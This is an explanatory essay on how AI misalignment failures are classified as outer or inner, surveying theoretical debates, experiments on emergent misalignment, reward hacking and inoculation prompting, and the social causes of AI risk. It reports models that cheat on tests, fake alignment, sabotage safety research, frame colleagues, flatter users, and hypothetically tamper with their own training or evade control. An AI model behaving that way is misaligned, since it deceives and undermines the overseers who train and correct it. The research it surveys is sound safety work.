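In the cases so far, training ends before the failure begins. Ngo expects highly capable systems to keep learning after deployment, as new rewards adjust their weights. This would give developers another chance to prevent a failure, but whether they can use it depends on how easily the system's goals change.

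If the goals change easily, developers who notice misbehaviour can quickly train it away. When such a system still causes harm, Ngo holds the rewards during deployment primarily responsible and calls the failure online outer misalignment. If the goals are robust, even many penalties may not change them. A system that loses reward for lying might keep its goal and learn only that people catch that kind of lie. Ngo notes that people also learn quickly but often keep strong goals, such as the desire to survive, despite much discouragement. When a system with robust goals causes harm, the main cause lies earlier. Perhaps better rewards could have changed the goals while they were still flexible, which would make the original failure outer, or the inductive bias was too strong for any rewards to overcome.

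Goals can be more or less robust. A system might need 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates to lose a bad goal, and Ngo sees no need for a fixed boundary. For those who want one, Ngo borrows Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes settings, where a catastrophe would take many steps, and high-stakes settings, where a few steps could set it in motion. An online failure is outer if better feedback could have changed the system's goals before it was too late.

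Suppose the support assistant needs 1,000 corrections to stop giving false reassurance, and each false reassurance costs the company one refund. The company can afford those refunds while it corrects the assistant. If the assistant could also disable the company's control over its training within five steps, the 1,000 corrections would come too late. The assistant's goals are equally robust in both cases, but only the first could be an online outer failure.

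Ngo generally finds it easier to assess how robust a system's goals are than to judge the stakes, which requires predicting how the system will affect the world. Stakes matter more when developers evaluate a system to decide whether to shut it down. Shah thinks the distinction can't be used to sort real failures, because the real world is always high-stakes. One reader of Ngo's post doubted that feedback would matter much in the most frightening cases, since an AI trying to avoid being changed could probably tamper with the process updating it.

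### Sorting failures or planning work

Shah concluded that people should stop trying to sort every failure into outer or inner misalignment. He accepted that the boat in CoastRunners and the agent in CoinRun were clear cases, but thought many others were not. He thought the distinction could help structure a plan. Developers first decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that provides it. They then look for new situations in which the AI would act badly, and fix the behavior by including those situations in training or changing the network's design.

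Outer alignment roughly means building the feedback process, and inner alignment roughly means dealing with new situations. But if good feedback has to take the AI's reasons into account, the feedback process includes looking inside the network for deception, which researchers have traditionally treated as inner alignment. Shah would therefore drop both terms, even for planning, and instead discuss the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

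A commenter on a related post defended the terms as names for risks. In this usage, outer misalignment is the risk that bad reward signals lead to catastrophe, and inner misalignment is the risk that an AI pursues bad goals whether or not the rewards were faulty. Someone can recognise the second risk and address it without trying to "solve inner alignment", for example by restricting what a misaligned AI can do. DeepMind's safety team also used the feedback test to sort published risk models. These are easier to sort than real failures, because the person who writes a risk model can state that the feedback was good. But some risk models are as brief as Shah's plain scenario and omit the detail needed to classify them.

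The terms are still used, but with somewhat different meanings. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce them in 2019 and now works at Anthropic, describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. He describes inner alignment as the problem of getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. These definitions are closer to Shah's parts of a plan than to categories for sorting failures. A single failure can involve both problems, as when overseers reward answers that only look right and the model learns to aim at looking right.

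### When rewards depend only on behaviour

Steven Byrnes thinks the distinction works well for systems trained with what he calls "behaviorist" reward functions. In *The technical alignment problem* (last revised January 2026), he defines these as reward functions that depend only on the system's visible actions and the state of the world. Rewards for winning at chess or balancing a pole are behaviorist, as are nearly all the others in the research literature. A reward that depended partly on what the system was thinking would not be.

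When an AI is trained with a behaviorist reward, Byrnes calls it outer misalignment if the AI earns reward for doing the wrong thing, and inner misalignment if it earns reward for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. He considers the distinction useful because it helps developers see when not to change the reward function. If the AI already earns reward exactly when it does the right thing, any other behaviorist reward will sometimes reward the wrong thing or fail to reward the right one, so developers need to change something else, such as the training environment. Byrnes called both of Shah's scenarios inner misalignment because the AI never earned reward during training for behaviour that the programmers didn't want.

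Shah recognised this as the feedback test with "good feedback" defined by outputs alone. He agreed that the definition was meaningful but thought it a poor way to sort failures, since most would be a complicated mixture. Byrnes's rule is easy to apply when reviewers never make mistakes, but it helps less with the support assistant's 20 bad grades, where both kinds of failure occur in the same training run.

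Byrnes doesn't want developers to rely on behaviorist rewards, because he believes they would always produce badly misaligned AGI. He hopes developers will instead use rewards that take the system's thoughts into account. Under such a scheme, rewarding an AI for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons is a mistake in the reward function, so the distinction between outer and inner misalignment is no longer clear. The distinction is therefore clearest for behaviorist rewards, which Byrnes hopes will not be used to build AGI, though it can still help describe what would go wrong if they were.

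Byrnes also describes a case in which inner alignment is undesirable. He considers AI systems that learn in a way loosely modelled on the brain, with a reward function and a separate value function that learns to predict how much reward a plan will bring. Such a system is inner aligned when these predictions are correct. Suppose the AI considers hacking its reward signal and setting it to the maximum. A value function that predicts the result correctly will rate the plan highly, and the AI will carry it out. If the value function rates the plan poorly instead, the AI may leave the signal alone, but it is inner misaligned by definition. Byrnes would prefer the wrong prediction. He suggests judging each change to the value function by whether it brings the AI closer to what the designer intended, even if the change makes its reward predictions less accurate.

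### Can every failure be outer?

John Wentworth drew the line very differently. In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), he called training outer aligned only if every system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment. Suppose a system behaves badly after deployment. If it had the best possible training score, training was not outer aligned, because a top-scoring system turned out to be bad. If it didn't, the training method failed to find a system with the best score. So if training is outer aligned, inner misalignment can arise only because the training method is imperfect.

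By this reasoning, an AI that deceives its trainers and gets a perfect score is an outer alignment failure. Both of Shah's scenarios are also outer alignment failures, as long as no other policy would have scored higher in training.

Wentworth illustrated the difference with evolution, treating reproduction in the ancestral environment as the training objective. Our ancestors had no birth control pills, so wanting birth control reduces reproduction only in the modern environment. Wentworth therefore called it an outer failure. Masturbation was possible in the ancestral environment and presumably wasted some effort, so a more thorough search would have removed it, and Wentworth called it an inner failure. One commenter questioned the biology, suggesting that masturbation might have health benefits.

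Wentworth gives a clearer example of inner failure: a gene that increases its own chance of being passed on while making the organism slightly less fit. Such a gene exploits a weakness in how evolution searches. A network that could exploit a weakness in its training method would be a similar problem.

An early commenter objected that Wentworth's definition would make almost everything outer misalignment. No training environment is identical to the real world, so nearly any failure after deployment could count as the fault of training. Wentworth replied that the environments needn't be identical, as long as the training method produced systems that could cope with the differences that mattered. Another commenter gave an extreme example in which developers add a 0 to every input in training and a 1 to every input afterwards. A system could then behave perfectly on inputs with a 0 and terribly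 on inputs with a 1, so even this trivial change would make training outer misaligned under the definition.

Hubinger, whose definition Wentworth had used, said he had meant it to cover only the objective. He calls an objective outer aligned if all the models that perform best on it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, are aligned. The unlimited data include everything the model would encounter after deployment. A deceptive model has to misbehave somewhere in those data and score worse as a result, so it can't be among the best models. Under this definition, deception is therefore always an inner alignment failure.

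Wentworth answered that unlimited data would not be enough, because how often each case occurs also matters. For example, a medical scan may not contain enough information to show for certain whether a patient has cancer. If 60 per cent of the training patients with a certain image had cancer but only 40 per cent of later patients with that image did, guessing cancer would be best in training but wrong later. For reinforcement learning, Hubinger proposed avoiding this problem by defining the best policy relative to the environment the model would actually face.

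Wentworth later added a note that much of the dispute had been about definitions. Hubinger and Ngo counted failures to generalize as inner misalignment, while he had counted them as outer. In their terms, he was arguing that outer alignment, full optimization and no generalization errors together guarantee an aligned system. He still maintained that a network with its own internal search was a separate problem only to the extent that it exploited flaws in the training method.

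Wentworth's result follows naturally if the specified goal includes the training environment, as it does for Kenton and colleagues. If the specified goal includes only the objective, we can keep a separate name for goal misgeneralization, which was the original worry.

### The chisel and the statue

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner objects to the plan that the distinction suggests, which he describes as writing an objective that captures what people want, then training an AI on it so that the AI cares about nothing else. He thinks developers need neither a perfect objective nor an AI devoted to it, and that achieving either might be harder than alignment itself.

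Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and they score its plans by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect each plan to produce. If the AI comes to care about the score rather than about diamonds, it will look for plans that fool the person, and the developers will need a score that it cannot game, however clever it becomes. Turner was 95 per cent confident that objectives of this sort could always be gamed in some way. He would rather train an AI to care about diamonds directly.

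The reward function doesn't have to express the developers' final goal. Turner compares it to a chisel, which needn't look like the statue it carves. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifting the paws isn't the trainer's final goal, but rewarding it helps the dog learn to stand.

Turner also argues from human psychology. The brain has circuits that produce reward, but people don't spend their lives maximising it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate his reward circuits. Under the usual definition, such values are inner alignment failures, and Turner argues that human values have never formed in any other way. He treats this as fairly weak evidence against the plan, about one bit, which would double the odds against it. People and AI systems learn differently, as the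 imaginary opponent in his essay points out.

The same opponent objects that rewarding a chess program for winning works very well. Turner agrees, since the rules of chess define winning exactly. One of his readers accepted the comparison with a chisel but concluded that alignment may be harder than it looked, because developers have less control over an AI's values if rewards shape them only indirectly. Another reader argued that the reward still has to be right in situations that come up during training. If the AI hides a diamond and the scoring system gives the wrong score, that mistake could change what the AI values. Turner disagreed and asked which difficult situations would need correct rewards.

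Some people who talk about outer and inner alignment have a less demanding plan. Christiano told Turner that a reward needn't exactly match what people want, as long as the AI can't predict where the two will differ in situations it could reach. Hubinger gave Turner a looser definition, in which a reward for collecting gold coins is meant to produce an AI that cares about gold coins. The plan could still work even if the scoring system could in principle be fooled. Turner had fewer objections to this version.

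His argument is about how to build an aligned AI, and failures can still be sorted as outer or inner. But it shows that a gap between the specified goal and the trained system isn't always bad. Suppose the subscription company rewards closed tickets, and the assistant learns to solve customers' problems instead. It closes 60 tickets a day instead of a possible 100, so it does poorly on the specified goal, but the company is better off. Ngo doesn't call this inner misalignment, because he reserves the term for behaviour that is both undesirable and low-scoring.

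## What experiments on language models show about the boundary

The AI that imprisons programmers and the assistant with 20 bad grades are hypothetical, but since 2025 researchers have run experiments on real language models in which both a flaw in the training signal and the way the model generalizes affect its behavior. In several of these experiments, the researchers kept the flawed answers or reward and changed only the accompanying instructions, and the trained models behaved differently.

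### The same code, requested differently

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies insecure code without a warning. The models then misbehaved well beyond programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. A follow-up, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), reports that about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were misaligned. The rate rose to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

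Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that each user explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The second control is more informative because its answers were identical to those that had made the first model misaligned. They suggested that a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher, whereas giving it without warning to someone who wanted a working program suggests bad intentions.

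### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on examples has no reward function, because the model learns to imitate the answers. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reported a similar spread in reinforcement learning. The model practised on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, where a program could pass the tests without solving the problem. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the model first learned about such tricks either from a system prompt or from training on synthetic documents that discussed them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the tricks whenever the model used them.

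The model was rewarded only for passing tests, and it learned to cheat on them. It also began to misbehave in settings unrelated to the tests. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several remedies. Safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment from tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. They also tried keeping the faulty reward but telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked the reward, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic said it had started using this technique to train Claude.

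### Asking for what one doesn't want

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, train as usual, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two teams developed the technique independently and published papers on it in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". The model later replied to ordinary prompts in English, though often still in capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising. On their account, if the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training does little to change the model's general habits. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the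 model learns to use them more generally.

Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its emergent misalignment almost disappeared. A placebo prompt, which described a model that writes code for users but didn't mention errors, had no such effect. They argue that the teaching requests in the original experiment were also a kind of inoculation.

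In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on programs that passed the one test it could see but failed others. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same programs without the request. Two of the four prompts that made this request left the model better at solving problems than before training, probably because it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write code in C#, worked much worse.

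The method can be fragile. In another of their experiments, a model learned to praise users whose answers to maths problems were always correct, and as a result it also agreed with wrong ones. Telling it in training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a 2026 conference paper, rebuilt the maths test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the right answer. The method also requires developers to know which behaviour to ask for, and they may not know this if the fault in their data is subtle.

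### Mixed results from replications

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so the model had to cheat to pass. They scored the trained models on ten measures of misalignment, including whether a model would frame a human colleague to increase its influence. Higher scores mean more misalignment.

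| Training tasks | Addition | Did the models learn to cheat? | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to cheating | None | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Open to cheating | Prompts calling cheating acceptable | Yes | Close to that of models that never learned to cheat |
| Open to cheating | Earlier training on documents that presented cheating favourably | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Loopholes closed | None | No | Low |

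The ranges cover five training runs with nothing added and four with the documents. By the end of training, models in both groups cheated almost every time.

The roughly 56,000 documents conveyed much the same message as the prompts, that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weak tests. They seemed to work, since the model defended reward hacking in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the original model already associated cheating with bad character, and that there were too few documents to override this. The model didn't already link cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, and documents that made this link did affect its later answers to ethical questions.

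Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results from four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but their wider misalignment varied greatly from test to test. One version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, trained on documents about the tricks, framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of Betley and colleagues' questions. In a comparison of six prompts on the same Olmo model, inoculation didn't clearly help, and the highest misalignment rates on two tests came with inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars made the comparison hard to interpret. They also suggested that weaker open models may not associate cheating with immorality as strongly as Claude does.

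Inoculation worked much better in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, another 2026 conference paper. It tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, two of which had received alignment training during pretraining. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in all three.

### Suppressed, or waiting for a cue

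Researchers normally test inoculated models without the training prompt. Good results could therefore mean either that the model never learned the bad behaviour, or that it learned to behave badly only when something in the prompt resembles its training.

Dubiński and colleagues found evidence of the second. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version of the insecure-code data and asked it general questions. With ordinary wording, it gave almost no misaligned answers, as in the original experiment. When they put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent, so it depends on the model.

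The cues can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included 90 answers fitting Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31 per cent of replies to questions in the format of those 90 examples. The researchers also inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine almost never claimed to be Hitler when they had no system prompt, but did so nearly every time they were given that instruction again. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

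The training method affects how much of this hidden misalignment remains. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they used that prompt again, models trained on another model's answers were misaligned 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for models trained on their own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Reinforcement learning normally uses a model's own answers, and Anthropic's runs included reasoning, so both findings may help explain why inoculation worked so well there. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the inoculation prompt to finished answers and then fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained, especially when the model acted as an agent.

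Changing the prompt between training and testing can reduce bad behaviour even if the training prompt didn't ask for that behaviour. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeated several inoculation experiments with irrelevant prompts, and in the insecure-code experiment one of these prompts substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways removed its benefit, because training then had no fixed wording to act as a cue. The experiments used weaker models and one training run per result, but they mean that some of the apparent effect of inoculation comes from testing models in a different setting from the one they trained in.

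The removal of the inoculation prompt before testing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In the experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, prompts asking for the bad behaviour gave more protection than placebo prompts, which were also removed before testing, and some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test. Tan and colleagues' placebo result supports the same conclusion. Nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes across different experiments.

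### What the reward leaves open

The teaching control is the strongest evidence that the reward alone doesn't determine where a fault lies. Betley and colleagues trained two models on the same answers and changed only the requests. Only one model was broadly misaligned on ordinary questions, and someone who saw only the answers couldn't have predicted which one.

The reinforcement learning experiments support a slightly weaker version of this. They used the same reward function, which rewarded cheating, with and without the inoculation prompt. But the model wrote its own answers, so its training data changed too. For example, models usually start cheating sooner if they have permission, and they may reason about it differently. Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat under both prompts but became broadly misaligned under only one.

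Counting the instructions as part of the specified goal is one way to explain the difference. Insecure code is a bad answer for a user who wants a working program but a good one for a teacher who needs an example of a mistake. On this reading, the first model got bad feedback and the second got good feedback, so the misalignment was outer. Wichers and colleagues describe their method in these terms. Developers usually try to make the oversight match the task, but here "we modify our instructions to align with our oversight".

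Suppose the subscription company can't repair its reward for closed tickets, so it tells the assistant during training that closing tickets is all that matters. The instruction and the reward now agree, but neither reflects the company's wish to have its customers' problems solved. If both belong to the specified goal, the company has moved that goal further from its wishes, yet the experiments suggest that the assistant may behave better as a result.

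A defender could reply that the company also wants an assistant that follows instructions, and the new prompt teaches the model to follow them rather than ignore them. That is reasonable for a prompt saying cheating is allowed in a particular exercise. It is less convincing for "You are a malicious, evil assistant", because hardly any developer wants a model that obeys such a prompt.

The other explanation for the difference is that the reward was equally faulty under both prompts and the models generalized from it differently, which makes the wider misalignment inner. Several results fit this better. Tan and colleagues got emergent misalignment from answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those answers did no obvious harm, but the "malicious" prompt reduced the misalignment there too. In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*,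 a member of one inoculation project gave up the theory that the method works by making the instructions match the behaviour. The commenter now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

What a model learned earlier also matters. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that the character Alice speaks German and the character Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. A model fine-tuned on the same answers with the same prompt, but without the earlier training, spoke German as Bob too. Instructions and rewards together therefore don't determine the result either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) predicted, before any fine-tuning, where misalignment would spread. It measured how far the original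 model's internal activity on a test prompt was from its activity on the training data. In all twelve settings, misalignment was lower on prompts that were further away.

It seems best to classify the cheating and the wider misbehaviour separately. Training rewarded cheating, so the cheating is outer misalignment on any of the three tests. Training never rewarded the wider misbehaviour, which included sabotaging research and framing a colleague. Whether that also counts as outer misalignment depends on whether a fault in the feedback is enough, or the feedback must also explain why the fault's effects spread as they did. Developers can act without settling this question, because they can close the loophole, change the prompt or do both.

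### Is the root cause too plain?

One objection is that the researchers caused these failures on purpose. Jose and Stastny broke the tests, and MacDiarmid and colleagues made sure their model knew how to cheat. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes, the models neither cheated nor became broadly misaligned. One could argue that the bad reward was the root cause, and that the cheating and broad misalignment were side effects.

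The objection is right about the cheating, and it gives developers a good reason to repair faulty tests first. It is also a reason not to use these experiments to estimate how often ordinary training produces broad misalignment. But it explains less well why the misalignment spread beyond cheating. Closing the loopholes prevented the wider misalignment in Llama, but so did adding a sentence to the prompt while leaving every loophole open. Golechha and colleagues rewarded similar tricks in several models, and the wider effects differed from model to model. A faulty reward may be necessary for the misalignment in these experiments, but it doesn't determine how far the misalignment spreads.

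The fault isn't always obvious, either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) reversed the order of inoculation. They had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution that cheated, and fine-tuned models on the remaining 146 without that prompt. Cheating became more common in GPT-4o and less common in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But every model they compared cheated more after this training than after standard training, which kept the encouraging prompt.

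Some readers suspected that a few cheating solutions had gone undetected, but the researchers had checked many by hand and removed two or three that their automated judge had missed. The reasoning that accompanied the solutions is a likelier source of the problem. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and 32 per cent contained a stated intention to pass the tests. Turner thinks that training strengthened this kind of reasoning along with the honest answers. One reader pointed out that training favours whatever most easily produces the same text, which may not be the reasoning that originally produced it. Another suggested training on the answers alone, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test.

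A developer who checked only the answers would have found nothing to correct in this case. The failure is inner misalignment if good feedback only has to reward good answers, but outer misalignment if those answers must also come from good reasoning.

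## Separating technical causes from social causes

A flawed reward or a bad generalization explains how a system became misaligned. It doesn't explain why people trained the system that way, or why they deployed it before finding the fault. The technical cause is whatever in the design, data or training made the system misaligned. The social cause is whatever in people's motives, incentives or institutions led them to build or deploy a dangerous system. A risk model usually needs both, because a misaligned system does no harm if nobody runs it.

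### One bad reward, several explanations

In the version of the support assistant that earned reward for closed tickets, the technical cause is that false reassurance closes a ticket. The social cause may be that nobody at the company realised that a reassured customer stops writing. Or the staff may have realised, but a rival was about to launch and a better measure would have taken three months to build. Or an engineer with a grudge may have picked the measure to damage the company. In all three cases the fault lies in the specified goal, and someone who inspects only the reward function and the training logs can't tell which of these happened.

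Locating misalignment in the trained system or the developer's goals doesn't explain why it arose either. The practice conversations may have left out app-store subscriptions because nobody thought of them, or because collecting more data would have delayed the launch. Managers who want to trap customers may be greedy, or they may dislike trapping customers but do it because rivals who do so can charge less.

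"Ignorance, haste or malice" is a rough list, and lawyers have a finer one. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, set out five levels:

- intent, where the harm is the aim
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect
- recklessness, where there is a known chance of harm
- negligence, where the person should have known of that chance
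- accident, where nobody could have expected them to know

If the subscription company suspected that its measure would reward false reassurance, it was reckless. If it had seen the assistant mislead customers in testing and launched it anyway, its conduct was closer to oblique intent. In the last case, the true accident, better motives would not have helped, but more research beforehand might have.

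### Bad actors and coordination failures

Some social causes are bad actors, people who want the harm or don't mind it, such as the malicious developers in models of AI-enabled coups. The obvious remedies are to keep dangerous systems away from them and to deter them. Other social causes are coordination failures, in which everyone would prefer that everyone be careful, but anyone who is careful alone loses too much to the others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the competing companies, describes such a failure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he warns that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

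Such a race can trap well-meaning companies, as a hypothetical example shows. Two companies are building similar systems, and each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one is fast, it earns 8 and the careful one earns 2. Each fast company also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company 40, so its speed costs each of them 2 on average.

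| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 5 | 0 |
| Company is fast | 6 | 1 |

The table shows the company's expected payoff after subtracting expected losses from disasters. Whatever the rival does, the company gets 1 more by being fast than by being careful. The rival faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 1 each, although each would get 5 if both were careful. Neither wants a disaster, and replacing either chief executive with a kinder one who still had to keep the company in business would not change the outcome.

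A law that fined fast companies would end this race, and a technical advance could too. Suppose researchers find a quicker way to train safely, so that a company which is fast alone earns 6 and its careful rival earns 4. After subtracting losses from disasters, being fast against a careful rival is now worth 4, less than the 5 from being careful. Against a fast rival, being careful is worth 2 and being fast is worth 1. Each company now does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, without any law or treaty. So a technical problem, the slowness of safe training, partly caused the original race.

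*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* reports that competitive pressure is the social factor mentioned most often in risk models, though it uses the term loosely to cover all sorts of harmful social dynamics. The author began the survey worried mainly about the technical problem, but came to think that in most of the risk models, the technical causes go unaddressed because society fails to regulate, take its time or agree not to deploy unsafe systems.

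### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers in 2019 commonly divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use one unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels describe only the last step in a chain of causes, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policies then tend to focus on that step, for example through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how technology shapes people's surroundings and incentives, and how those in turn shape the technology.

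Their example of incentives affecting AI is a crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

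Technology can also change incentives. On one account, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War while working as designed, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped a state track its enemy's submarines and missile launchers, the enemy might feel pressed to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems directly. This risk has a social cause and involves no misaligned system, so studying how an AI was trained would not reveal a technical cause.

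Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the perspectives by asking what would have to change to reduce the risk. Someone looking at misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or access, and someone looking at accidents wants a more careful or competent engineer. Someone taking the structural perspective assumes that changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

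On this scheme, misuse and structure are both social. Accidents look technical but may have social causes further back, as the Uber crash did. The three categories therefore overlap, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concludes that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, since any risk can be viewed structurally. We can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. Another reader complained that the post was too quick to call the Uber crash an accident, since the engineers must have realised that they were making the car less safe. The post's author replied that the structural label now seemed to add mostly confusion. Things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. Nobody had a way to measure how much each contributes, which we would need in order to name a risk after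 its main cause.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, has four risk areas, one more than Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because it splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes according to what the AI knew.

| Area | What happens | Key driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | The system helps a hacker to attack critical infrastructure |
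| Misalignment | The system causes harm that it knows the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | An assistant gives a convincing answer that it knows is wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and similar factors | People gradually lose control as AI takes over political and economic decisions |

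Knowledge matters in this scheme, but Shah and colleagues define it very broadly. A system counts as knowing about a harm if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, so the system could in principle predict it. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could detect it in the network's internal activity. If an assistant jokes about death to a user at a funeral without having been told where the user is, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so the joke counts as a mistake.

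The plan divides the causes of misalignment within a system into incorrect inputs to training and flawed thinking from other causes, which roughly correspond to outer and inner misalignment. It warns that the two may not be clearly separable. In one of its scenarios, an AI that trades shares loses reward only when someone catches it insider trading. Training has rewarded it for getting away with fraud, and the AI has also learned to keep track of whether anyone will notice.

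This definition of misalignment concerns the technical cause. Shah and colleagues say that one can assess whether a model is misaligned on given inputs by examining the model alone, whereas the other three areas of risk require looking at how people use it. Two companies that release the same assistant therefore have the same misalignment problem, even if one tested it honestly and thoroughly and the other rushed it out while suspecting that it lied. The social causes are mainly misuse and structural risk. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because each tends to need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions. Their plan covers technical work, but they call governance "equally if not more important".

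The two schemes use "structural" differently. In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural only if no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. The Uber crash is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration of structural causes, but it was not structural under DeepMind's definition, because leaving the car's emergency braking on would have prevented it. Someone who counted incidents under that definition would therefore miss much of the harm caused by competitive pressure, since it usually involves a person who could have resisted the pressure. Shah and colleagues call their four areas "not a categorization" and expect many real scenarios to mix several of them.

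### Taking away one cause at a time

Both schemes rely on a counterfactual test, in which something counts as a cause if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. The test works well for ruling causes out. For example, better vision would not have saved Uber's victim, because the car had already detected her in time.

The test is less useful for choosing between causes. If the emergency brake had triggered less easily, the engineers would have had no reason to switch it off. If they had been under no pressure to impress anyone, they could have left it on despite this flaw. Either change would probably have prevented the crash, so by this test the crash had both a technical cause and a social one. Risk models often combine causes in the same way, with a misaligned system and a company too rushed to notice the misalignment.

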